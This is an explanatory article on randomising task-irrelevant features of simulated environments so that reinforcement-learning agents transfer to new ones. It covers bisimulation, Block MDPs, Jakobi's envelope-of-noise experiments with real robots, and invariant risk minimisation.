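# Randomising task-irrelevant parts of an environment so that reinforcement-learning agents transfer to new ones

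## What does it mean to randomise parts of an environment that do not matter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent usually trains in a simulator, and what it learns there often stops working when the environment changes slightly. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that perform badly in slightly adjusted versions of their training environment and often fail when only the random seed is new.

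Domain randomisation is a common way to help agents transfer to new environments. The designer chooses elements of the simulated environment, such as lighting or wall colour, and the simulator gives them new random values throughout training, in the hope that the agent will learn to rely on whatever stays the same. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car. Its cameras record the colour of buildings and the kind of trees along the road, but driving depends on traffic lights, road signs, pedestrians and how other vehicles move. A car that has learned to use only these in two cities has a fair chance of coping in a third.

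### The mouse and the cheese

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses grid mazes in which a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. Suppose the walls also had a colour.

The mouse is the agent. At every step it receives an observation, here a picture of the whole maze from above, and chooses an action: up, down, left or right. An episode lasts until the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time. The mouse's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action, given what the mouse observes.

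The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the rewards R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the mouse got there. The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

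r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, cheese reached on the fifth move is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and cheese reached on the eleventh is worth about 0.35, so the shorter path is better.

A state is a full description of the situation, while an observation is only the part the agent receives. If the mouse sees the whole maze from above, it can work out the state from the picture. If it saw only the neighbouring squares, two different corridors might look the same, and the problem would become a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

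Modern agents use neural networks. The earlier layers turn the picture x into a list of numbers, φ(x), called the representation. The later layers choose a move from those numbers alone, so anything the representation leaves out cannot influence the mouse's behaviour.

### Levels and transfer

A single maze is one MDP, but randomisation needs a collection of them, which is usually modelled as a contextual MDP. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced this model for problems where the dynamics and rewards depend on a fixed hidden parameter, called the context. Its example was a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, location or device. In the broader version that Kirk and colleagues use, the context can also determine what the agent observes and where it starts. The simulator draws a context c from a distribution p(c) at the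 start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. Each context produces one level, which here is a maze with its plan, wall colour and piece of cheese.

Researchers use three overlapping terms for ways of producing variety. Domain randomisation means training on levels that the simulator draws at random from a fixed distribution, usually a new level each episode. Procedural generation means that an algorithm, rather than a designer, builds the levels, typically from a random seed. Data augmentation changes the observations but not the environment, for instance by recolouring the pictures before the network learns from them. Kirk and colleagues treat procedural generation as a form of domain randomisation, since both give the agent a set of levels to sample from. Augmentation is narrower in practice. It can repaint a wall in a stored picture, but if it moved the wall, the picture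 would no longer match what happened when the mouse walked that way.

A mouse that does well in its training levels may have learned to find cheese, or it may have learned those levels. To tell which, researchers test it in unseen levels. Zero-shot transfer is its performance there without any further training. Procgen, a widely used set of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels, works this way: in its standard "easy" setting the agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game and then faces the game's full range of levels. The generalisation gap of a policy π is the difference between the two results:

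gap(π) = average return in training levels − average return in unseen levels

A mouse that averages 0.60 in its training mazes and 0.35 in new ones has a gap of 0.25. The gap alone can mislead, because a mouse that wanders at random does equally badly everywhere and has a gap of about zero. The gap also shrinks if the unseen mazes are easier. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods first by their return in unseen levels, with the gap as a supplement.

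Tests on "unseen" environments also vary widely in difficulty. In Procgen, the new levels come from the same distribution as the old ones, but in other tests they may not. Kirk and colleagues imagine training an agent in a simulator that varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values the agent has met only separately, while a friction of 0.2 is outside the range it trained on. They see no reason to expect a standard agent to handle values outside that range correctly unless the designer builds in further knowledge or lets the agent adapt.

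### A test for irrelevance

Wall colour plainly has nothing to do with finding cheese, but "plainly" is not a definition. The most common exact one uses bisimulation, a way of sorting states into groups whose members are interchangeable as far as behaviour goes. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, illustrate it with a robot that washes dishes. New wallpaper in the kitchen changes nothing about the job, so two situations with the same dishes in the same places belong in one group, whatever is on the walls. Formally, a grouping is a bisimulation if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group meet two conditions for every action a:

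1. They give the same reward: R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a).
2. They have the same chance of leading to each group G: P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a).

In a maze with a fixed plan and cheese position, a state consists of the mouse's square and the wall colour. We group together all states with the same square. Suppose the mouse moves right from C3 to D3, once with red walls and once with blue. The first condition holds because the mouse earns 1 in both cases if the cheese is on D3, and 0 in both otherwise. The move leads to "D3, red" in the red maze and "D3, blue" in the blue one. Both states belong to the same group, which the mouse reaches with probability 1 in either maze, so the second condition holds too. That condition has to refer to groups because the colour persists, and a mouse in a red maze never arrives in a blue one. The same reasoning works for every square and every move, so wall colour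 is irrelevant in the exact sense.

Colour would matter if it affected how the mouse moves. Suppose that red paint is sticky, and a mouse next to a red wall fails half the time when it tries to move. The step from C3 to D3 then succeeds with probability 0.5 in the red maze and 1 in the blue one, so the second condition fails and colour is part of the task.

A correlation with reward does not make colour relevant. If every red maze in training happened to have its cheese in the top left corner, the mouse could use the colour to find it. But a red maze and a blue maze with the same layout, and with the cheese and mouse in the same places, would still behave identically. Colour would be a spurious cue, a feature that predicts reward during training but has no lasting connection to the task.

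The second condition makes the definition recursive, because the groups that a state can lead to must themselves satisfy both conditions. Things that affect reward only later therefore count as relevant. This idea is central to *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020), which argues that an element matters if it influences the present reward or something that will influence a later one. In CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the immediate reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities. In the maze, a wall six squares away does not affect the next reward, but it does affect which way the mouse should turn.

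Bisimulation compares states under every action, including bad ones, so it requires more information than an agent needs to choose well. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) describes an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The most compact representation that still allows perfect choices has just two values, one for "accept" and one for "reject". Similarly, a mouse could group all the squares from which "up" is the best move, but bisimulation separates those squares if they lie at different distances from the cheese. Bisimulation also separates states if their rewards differ even slightly, and researchers who want to train networks with it usually replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance between states.

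### Block MDPs and invariant representations

We can also assume that an environment as a whole separates what matters from how it looks. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) named this assumption the Block MDP. The environment has a limited number of hidden states. Each hidden state s produces observations x with probabilities q(x | s), and the agent receives only x. Unlike in a POMDP, each observation can come from only one hidden state. The observations therefore fall into separate blocks, one per state, and there is a perfect decoder, a function that maps each observation to the state that produced it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of theoretical results, uses this decoder to define a Block MDP as an environment where transitions and rewards depend on an observation only through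 its decoded state.

The decoder is useful because many different pictures can show the same hidden state. A maze with a fixed plan, a fixed piece of cheese and 40 open squares has 40 hidden states. If it also has 50 wall squares, each in one of eight colours, each state can appear in 8⁵⁰ different pictures, a number with 46 digits. An agent that treated each picture as a new situation could not use what it learned from one picture in the next.

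*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* applies the Block MDP to a family of environments, which is the version useful for randomised training. These environments share their hidden states, dynamics and rewards, but each has its own way of turning states into observations. The same observation must also never represent different states in different environments. Painting walls black and floors white in some levels, and the reverse in others, could break this condition, because the same image might then show two different mazes. Some theorems about varied training, including the main one in that paper, assume a Block MDP and so depend on conditions like this one, while others apply to contextual MDPs in general.

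Some distractions change during an episode, like clouds drifting behind a road. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) covers these with an extension of the Block MDP called the exogenous Block MDP. Its hidden state has two parts, a relevant part s and a noise part ξ. The noise changes on its own, regardless of the agent's actions, and affects neither s nor the reward.

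Their account of a perfect encoder also gives an exact meaning to "invariant representation". Take two pictures x and x⁺ with the same relevant state, and a third, x⁻, with a different one. The representation should satisfy

φ(x) = φ(x⁺) ≠ φ(x⁻)

The equality expresses invariance, meaning that the network produces the same numbers when the walls are repainted. The inequality is needed because a network could satisfy the equality by producing the same numbers for every picture. Such a network would ignore wall colour, but the mouse could not use its numbers to find the cheese.

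### Appearance, layout and physics

By the bisimulation test, wall colour is irrelevant to the task but layout is not, because a wall between C3 and D3 would stop the agent from stepping right from C3. Designers still randomise layout, along with physical properties such as friction, so the word "randomisation" covers three different demands on the agent.

The agent can see the environment's appearance and should ignore it. It can also see the layout, but must read it afresh in every level, because a new layout changes the right move even though the rule "reach the cheese" stays the same. Physics is usually hidden. An image of the maze doesn't show how slippery the floor is, so the mouse must either move in a way that works on any floor or infer the friction from the results of its own steps. A self-driving car faces all three kinds of variation, because the light changes with the time of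 day, the streets differ between towns, and the road's grip depends on its surface.

A single randomised simulator can mix these kinds. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, list mass, centre of mass and inertia among the usual parameters, along with lighting, texture and colour, and add noise in the robot's sensors. Test environments cover the kinds unevenly. Of the 55 that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the starting state (which includes layout), 29 the observations and 19 the dynamics, and many varied more than one. Kirk and colleagues attribute the unevenness to how much easier it is to redraw or rearrange a scene than to build a physics engine with adjustable laws.

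Invariance means different things for appearance and layout. For appearance, the representation should discard colour. For layout, it must keep the walls, since the mouse needs them, but it should discard the memorised identity of the level, such as "this is maze 17, and in maze 17 the cheese is at the end of the second corridor". Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, compares memorised multiplication tables with knowing how to multiply. The tables give quick answers, but only for the pairs of numbers in them.

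*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple example of this. The agent sees only the squares next to it, and in every level a trail of blue tiles leads to the goal. One training level also contains a shortcut. An agent that recognises this level from its first observation can skip the trail and arrive sooner, so it gets more reward by memorising the level than by following the tiles. If a new level opens with the same first observation but has its goal elsewhere, the agent mistakes it for the training level and probably goes the wrong way. Agents also memorise levels in more complex environments. When the same researchers trained ordinary agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, a linear classifier could identify the current level from the agent's representation 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

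The standard measure of such knowledge is the level information I(Z;L), the mutual information between the representation Z and the training level L. It is zero when the representation contains no information about the level, and with 200 equally frequent levels it can reach about 7.6 bits, enough to identify each one. Zero would be ideal for transfer, but often even an agent that has memorised nothing can't reach it. In the assembly-line example of Garcin and colleagues, some levels contain more defective parts than others, so the representation is "reject" more often in those levels, and even the two-valued representation contains a little information about the level. The same is true for a mouse that registers only "the cheese is to my left", because the cheese is to the left more often in some mazes than in others.

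## Why would random variation make an agent ignore something?

An agent learns to use any feature of its environment that helps it earn reward, whether or not the designer intended this. If random variation makes a feature helpful in some episodes and misleading in others, an agent that depends on it does worse on average than one that depends on a more reliable feature, so training moves the agent towards the more reliable one.

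Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997) gave an early and unusually explicit version of this argument. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traced the use of domain randomisation in robotics back to that paper.

Jakobi worked in evolutionary robotics, where a program breeds controllers for robots. A controller is a small neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands, so it plays the same role as a policy. The program starts with a population of random controllers, tests each one in several trials and averages the results into a score called fitness. Controllers with high fitness produce slightly altered offspring, those with low fitness tend to disappear, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of generations. This is slow on a real robot. One small wheeled robot took 65 hours to evolve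 a controller that could drive it around without collisions. A simulator is much faster, but controllers that do well in it often fail on the real robot, a problem roboticists call the reality gap.

Reinforcement learning usually improves one network step by step instead of breeding many, but it too works towards a good average. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, write the aim of domain randomisation as finding the network weights θ that maximise

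E_ξ [ J_ξ(θ) ]

Here ξ is one random draw of the simulator's settings, J_ξ(θ) is the expected return with those settings, and E_ξ is the average over all draws. Jakobi's argument is about this kind of average, so it applies to trained agents as well as evolved controllers.

### What a controller can safely rely on

Every simulation leaves out parts of the real world and models the rest inaccurately. Jakobi treats these as two separate problems.

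The designer first chooses the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands or how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall. These interactions form the base set, and the parts of the simulation that model them are called base set aspects. The simulation also contains implementation aspects, which have no basis in reality but which a controller could come to depend on. They exist because a simulator must produce values even for things the designer has not modelled, such as what the camera sees when it points at the ceiling.

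Implementation aspects can be hard to spot. Suppose a real sensor returns a value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction, but the simulated one always returns 7. The constant 7 is an accident of the program. A controller that responded only to a reading of exactly 7 could work perfectly in simulation and fail on the robot.

Jakobi then defines two properties that together are enough for a controller to work in reality:

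- A controller is *base set exclusive* if it performs its task using only the base set aspects and ignores every implementation aspect.
- A controller is *base set robust* if it still performs the task when the real interactions differ somewhat from the simulated ones.

Success here means the real robot does its job reliably. It doesn't have to move exactly as it did in simulation, so small errors in the model often do no harm.

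Jakobi separates the parts of a simulation that model the world reasonably well from the parts that are made up, called implementation aspects, whereas bisimulation separates what affects the task from what does not. A wall affects where a robot can drive, but if the simulator models the sensor readings from that wall badly, those readings are an implementation aspect and the controller has to work without them.

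### The recipe

Jakobi's method for producing such controllers has three steps:

1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and build a simulation that includes a model of it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, so much that a controller cannot score well reliably unless it ignores them all.
3. Vary every base set aspect at random from trial to trial as well, enough to cover the simulator's likely errors but not so much that no controller learns the task.

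Implementation aspects should vary so widely that they become useless to the controller, while base set aspects should vary only a little, because the controller still needs them. Designers usually have a rough idea of how inaccurate their simulation is, and Jakobi suggests using that estimate to set the range.

For the sensor that should return a value between 0 and 13, the simulator could return a constant 4 in one trial, a constant 11 in the next and rapidly changing values in a third. The agent can then rely only on the value staying between 0 and 13, which is also true of the real sensor.

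### An illustration with a wall marker

A made-up example shows how much variation it can take to make an agent ignore something. A maze has two arms, with cheese at the end of one. In 80% of levels the agent's picture shows clearly where the cheese is. In the other 20% the picture is unclear and the agent has to guess, so looking for the cheese succeeds 0.8 + 0.2 × ½ = 90% of the time. The maze also has a marker on the wall. In ordinary levels the marker is always on the cheese's side. In randomised levels the simulator puts it on a random side, so it is on the cheese's side half the time.

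If a share a of the levels is randomised, an agent that simply follows the marker succeeds with probability

(1 − a) × 1 + a × ½ = 1 − a/2

This is greater than 0.9 as long as a is less than 0.2. So if the designer randomises less than 20% of the levels, an agent that maximises its average reward should prefer the marker to the cheese, even though the marker is unreliable in some of its training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related result about rare levels in which pursuing a wrong goal stops earning reward.

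The agent could also combine the two strategies by reading the goal when the picture is clear and following the marker when it is not. If unclear pictures are equally common in ordinary and randomised levels, this succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − a/2), or 1 − a/10.

| Share of levels randomised | Follow the marker | Read the goal, guess if unclear | Read the goal, follow the marker if unclear |
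|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 10% | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% | 90% |

Once more than 20% of levels are randomised, the marker is a poor substitute for the cheese, but it remains a useful hint until every level is randomised. This is why Jakobi wants implementation aspects to be completely unreliable. With full randomisation, an agent that follows the marker has about a 0.1% chance of getting ten trials in a row right, compared with about 35% for one that reads the goal.

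The marker's position must also be unrelated to the correct arm. If the simulator moved the marker to the wrong arm in every level, the agent could always succeed by going to the opposite arm. In Jakobi's terms, the random instances must have nothing in common that a controller could use. A similar problem arises if only some levels are randomised and they look different from the rest. If only the randomised levels have a striped floor, for instance, the agent can follow the marker wherever the floor is plain, and training on the randomised levels won't discourage this.

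Jakobi concedes that designers can rarely guarantee that the instances have nothing in common. He conjectures that enough variation makes exploiting a feature far harder to evolve than ignoring it, but the 1997 paper does not measure whether this happens.

### Why the variation must come between trials

Adding a lot of noise to everything the simulator models badly can fail if the same kind of noise is present in every trial. A controller can then learn to rely on the noise, which the real world may not have.

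Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) observed this in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They built a detailed simulation of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot a few centimetres across, and evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. For each task they ran evolution five times without noise, five times with the amount of noise measured on the real robot, and five times with double that amount. They then loaded the controllers onto the robot and scored each out of 10 for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour.

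| Noise in simulation | Match, obstacle avoidance | Match, light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double the measured amount | 6.8 | 5.4 |

One of the controllers from the double-noise simulation depended on the extra noise. It used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received too little light for the network to register as a positive signal. In simulation, the doubled noise occasionally raised both readings at once, which moved the robot forward, and the controller looked close to optimal. On the real robot, which had only half as much noise, it jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. It scored 2 out of 10 for how well its behaviour matched the simulation.

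A simulation with no noise caused a similar problem. One obstacle-avoiding controller circled the simulated room endlessly by turning exactly 90 degrees at every corner. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route and ran into things because the network was blind on one side.

The sample was small, and the researchers scored the controllers subjectively. The other four light-seeking controllers evolved with double noise scored 6 or 7, so constant excess noise did not always lead to such a complete failure. Still, the one that failed shows how a network can come to depend on randomness.

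Jakobi's remedy was to change the kind of randomness from one trial to the next. An aspect might be noisy in one trial and constant in another, or bright in one and dark in another. Some noise within each trial is still necessary because real sensors and motors are noisy, but its level should also vary between trials so that a controller cannot come to depend on a particular amount.

### A maze without a junction

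Jakobi tested the recipe on two real robots. One was again the Khepera, which has eight infrared sensors with a range of about 8 cm. It had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on its left or right, and turn towards the same side at a T-junction. By then the light was behind it, so the controller had to remember which side the light had been on.

The simulation took about 300 lines of code and contained only straight corridors, with no T-junction. When the virtual robot had driven far enough along one corridor, the program turned it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of another, facing the wall. Because the robot's sensors had such a short range, their readings ahead and to the sides were the same as at a real junction. But behind the robot, the simulation had a solid wall where a real maze has the opening the robot just came through.

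Jakobi treated the sensor readings from that part of the wall as an implementation aspect. In some trials they were at their maximum, in others low, and in others completely random. At the start of each trial the program also drew new values for several other properties:

- the width of the corridors, from 13 to 23 cm
- the length of the first corridor, from 40 to 60 cm
- the length of the lit stretch, from 2 to 12 cm
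- the robot's starting direction, up to 22.5 degrees either side of straight ahead.

Which side the light was on also changed at random, but the controller had to use this information, much as a mouse has to use the layout of each new maze. To make the controllers base set robust, the program gave the robot's steering a slight drift that differed from trial to trial. It also varied the distances at which the infrared sensors responded.

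Each controller's fitness was its average score over ten trials, with a large bonus for turning the right way. Reliable controllers evolved in about 1,000 generations, which took four hours on a computer. The same number of trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi loaded one of the networks onto a Khepera robot and ran it 20 times in each of three real mazes, with corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. It turned the right way in all 60 runs, including those in the 11 cm corridor, which was narrower than any in the simulation.

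### A triangle under flashing lights

The other robot was the gantry robot at the University of Sussex, a camera assembly that hangs from a frame and moves like a small wheeled vehicle. It had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square of about the same size, both fixed to a black wall. Other researchers had already evolved controllers for this task in the real arena. These succeeded about 80% of the time under suitable lighting, but failed if someone opened the laboratory blinds during the day. They failed completely under lamps that switched on and off at different rates, which the laboratory called "disco lights".

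Jakobi's base set contained only how the robot moves and roughly how bright the walls appear. He did not try to simulate the lamps. Pixels showing black wall had values from 0 to 13, and pixels showing either of the white shapes had values from 14 to 15. Pixels showing the floor or ceiling could have any value from 0 to 15, so they were useless for the task.

How the values were generated within those ranges was an implementation aspect. At the start of each trial, the program chose whether they would change over time, change as the robot turned, or stay constant. A controller could therefore rely on white being brighter than black, but not on a particular shade or pattern of flicker. The program also tilted the simulated camera by random angles, shifted the corners of the shapes by up to 5 cm and varied the robot's momentum, because the real machine had a warped mirror, loose drive belts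 and rollers that slid along their rails.

The final controller made the robot turn on the spot until the triangle came into view and then drive towards it. The robot succeeded under the flashing lamps in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. One of the five failures happened when Jakobi blocked the light while polishing the rails, and in three others the robot ran out of time.

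Both experiments show that controllers evolved in very crude simulations can work on real robots, even in conditions that the simulation never modelled in detail. They are weaker evidence that the random variation was responsible, because Jakobi did not evolve controllers in the same simulations without the variation. Comparison with the earlier gantry controllers doesn't settle this either, because Jakobi also changed the kind of network and the breeding algorithm.

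### When variation is too much or unnecessary

Jakobi used new networks in the gantry experiment because the earlier researchers' type of network and algorithm had repeatedly failed to produce a reliable controller in the randomised simulation. The task was harder than the real one because the controller had to succeed with many slightly different cameras, motors and lighting patterns instead of one of each. This difficulty sets the upper limit on variation in the third step of the recipe, and the limit depends on the learner as well as the simulator. A crude simulation needs more variation to cover its errors, and if it needs more than the learner can handle, no useful controller evolves.

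The designer can also choose too small a base set. Randomisation then removes information that the task needs, and no controller can succeed. Even a sufficient base set rules out clever solutions that depend on real-world features the designer did not think of.

A simulation may contain so little that it has no irrelevant features to randomise. Jakobi (1998), in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, evolved a controller for an eight-legged robot with 16 motors. The simulation modelled only successful walking and four simple situations, such as an obstacle on the left or a bump at the front, each with fixed sensor values. The situations came in random order, but Jakobi added no variation to make the controllers base set exclusive (reliant only on features modelled on reality), because the simulated sensors carried no other information. The real robot then walked around and avoided obstacles, although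 Jakobi had no measurements of its movements. Leaving a feature out can therefore stop an agent from relying on it, just as randomising it can. This is less practical for a robot with a camera, whose images always include some background.

The recipe also requires designers to list the implementation aspects, and they cannot randomise one they have overlooked. Stanton, in *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, avoided the list by adding random noise to the controller's own weights, with a new draw for each trial. A simulated four-legged robot had to climb over a wall. When Stanton made the friction of the ground unpredictable, controllers evolved without the noise did significantly worse than before, while those evolved with it showed no significant change. This suggests that weight noise can make controllers more robust to errors in a simulator's physics. However, the experiment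 was entirely in simulation and contained no misleading feature like the wall marker, so it did not test whether weight noise makes controllers ignore one.

### How often to draw new values

Most robotics researchers now randomise once per episode, as Jakobi advised, though often for other reasons. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the field, calls this the most common practice but notes that it lacks "a rigorous theoretical justification", and gives practical reasons instead. Drawing new physical properties at every time step makes the results much more variable and usually means rebuilding the simulation each time. It can also produce impossible physics. If the cubes in a stack change size while their positions stay fixed, they overlap or lose contact, and correcting their positions at every step would make the stack move by itself.

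Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, apply the once-per-episode rule to a humanoid robot. They add disturbing forces to the robot's joints instead of varying a list of physical parameters. A small neural network computes these forces from the robot's current state, and the simulator draws new random weights for the network at the start of each episode. Within an episode, the same state therefore always produces the same disturbance, as it might with a faulty motor, but in the next episode it produces a different one. Cha and colleagues found that the resulting policies coped better with unfamiliar physics than policies from existing methods, both in simulation and on the real robot.

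Other results suggest that changes within an episode can work as well. Valassakis and colleagues compared methods on three real robot-arm tasks: reaching, pushing and sliding. One method drew new physical parameters for each episode, while another kept the physics fixed and pushed the simulated system with random forces at every time step. The random forces worked at least as well and were easier to set up, with 7 to 13 ranges to choose instead of 31 to 67 parameters. The researchers allowed only limited tuning for each task, so more tuning might have changed the ranking.

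Singh, Morisawa and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported that changes during an episode were much more effective, though they gave no figures for the comparison. They drew new values for the robot's joint friction, joint damping, link masses and centres of mass about every half second, which is less time than the robot needs to swing a leg forward. Their explanation is that friction in real joints is more complicated than the simulator's formula, and frequent changes keep the policy from adapting to any one version of that formula.

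These findings limit Jakobi's rule but do not contradict the reasoning behind it. A learner can exploit noise that is always present, but will not necessarily learn to do so, and most of the double-noise controllers of 1995 did not fail badly. The two recent studies also concern physics, where the aim is to make the policy robust, and neither tested whether the agent ignored a visible cue.

The best interval for changing appearance is also an open practical question. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) treats it as a setting to tune, with appearance changing at every simulation step or less often. The gantry simulation used more than one interval, with pixels that flickered in some trials and stayed constant in others.

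## When does varied training provably yield an invariant representation?

Jakobi only conjectured that enough random variation makes a learner ignore a feature. Later researchers proved results of this kind, mostly by analysing randomisation in terms of cause and effect. They showed which features a representation has to keep, how many environments a learner needs to find them, and what can go wrong.

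### Randomisation as intervention

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on. An intervention changes how one variable gets its value without changing how the others get theirs. A hard intervention, written do(X = x), fixes the variable X at the value x, as when a designer paints every wall red. A soft intervention changes the probabilities of X's values, as when the designer makes red walls more common.

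Each setting of a randomised simulator is an intervention on the variables the designer varies. If those variables don't affect the task, the causal relationships the task depends on are the same in every setting. Arjovsky (2019) describes domain randomisation this way in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*. The simulator supplies many training environments from a larger family that includes the real world. The learner looks for relationships that hold in all the training environments, in the hope that they hold in the whole family.

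Arjovsky shows what this would achieve. Suppose that the relationship between a representation and the quantity to predict differs by at most δ_INV between any two environments in the family, and that the error in training is at most δ_ERR for every value of the representation. If no single prediction can cost more than C, the error in any new environment is at most

δ_ERR + C·δ_INV

The learner can measure the first term but not the second, which depends on environments it was not trained on. The theorems below therefore address when a representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.

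### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) gives a method for finding the causes of a variable Y from data collected in several environments. For every subset of the other variables, the method fits a formula that predicts Y from that subset, then tests whether the prediction errors follow the same distribution in every environment. If no environment interferes with Y itself, the set of Y's direct causes passes this test with high probability. The method keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

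An example from Arjovsky's thesis shows why the comparison between environments matters. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = βY + noise

The number β differs between environments. If X₁ has mean 0 and all the random terms have variance 1, the best linear predictions of Y are:

| Variables used | Environment with β = 1 | Environment with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | X₁ | X₁ |
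| X₂ only | 0.67 X₂ | 0.44 X₂ |
| Both | 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ | 0.2 X₁ + 0.4 X₂ |

Within either environment, using both X₁ and X₂ gives the most accurate predictions, so data from only one environment gives no reason to drop X₂. Data from both environments shows that only the formula based on X₁ alone stays the same.

The method has serious limits. Thirty variables have more than a billion subsets to test, and every subset may fail if the assumed model is even slightly wrong. The method also requires meaningful variables, while an agent with a camera receives pixels. The cheese can appear anywhere in the picture, so no fixed set of pixels has a stable relationship with reward.

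### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and three colleagues proposed a method that learns its own features in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). A function Φ turns the input into features, and a second function w turns the features into a prediction. Rᵉ is the average prediction error, or risk, in environment e. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) chooses Φ and w to minimise

Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to the constraint that, for every training environment e,

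w ∈ arg min over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ)

The sum favours accurate predictions. The constraint requires the same w to be optimal for the features in every environment, which rules out features whose relationship to the target changes between environments.

This constraint is hard to enforce directly, so the practical version adds a penalty instead:

Σₑ ( Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ), evaluated at w = 1

Here Φ makes the whole prediction, and w is a dummy number that multiplies it. The gradient measures how quickly the error in environment e would change if w moved away from 1. A nonzero gradient means the predictions are not yet optimal in that environment, because rescaling them would reduce the error. λ sets how much weight invariance gets relative to accuracy.

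Arjovsky tested IRM on pictures of handwritten digits, each coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a random 25% of the labels were wrong, so the shape of the digit could predict the label only 75% of the time. The colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

| Training | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
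|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network relied on colour and did far worse than chance when the correlation reversed. IRM came close to the accuracy of the network that never saw colour.

The colour in this experiment is like the wall marker in the two-armed maze, which remained a useful hint until the simulator randomised it in every level. IRM can discard such a cue while it is still informative, provided that the cue's reliability differs between environments, but it needs each example to be labelled with its environment. If the two sets of coloured digits are mixed without environment labels, colour is just a cue that works 85% of the time. Ordinary domain randomisation usually provides no such labels, so it depends on making the cue useless.

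*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can then generalise worse than ordinary training. It is also extremely sensitive to which examples are sampled. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that matches the ideal invariant one on all but a small fraction p of the training observations. Its error rate therefore barely differs between training environments, with a variance of at most p²/4, but it can still fail in new environments. The same construction shows that several related methods can fail in this way.

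### Two environments or thousands

Arjovsky proved that two training environments are enough for a class of problems that includes the coloured digits. In these problems, the label has a hidden cause (the digit's shape) and a hidden effect with two possible values (the colour). The picture combines them without losing information about either. The colour's reliability must differ between the two environments, and the result holds for almost every pair of reliabilities. Any representation that gives an invariant prediction in both environments must then discard the colour, however flexible the network is.

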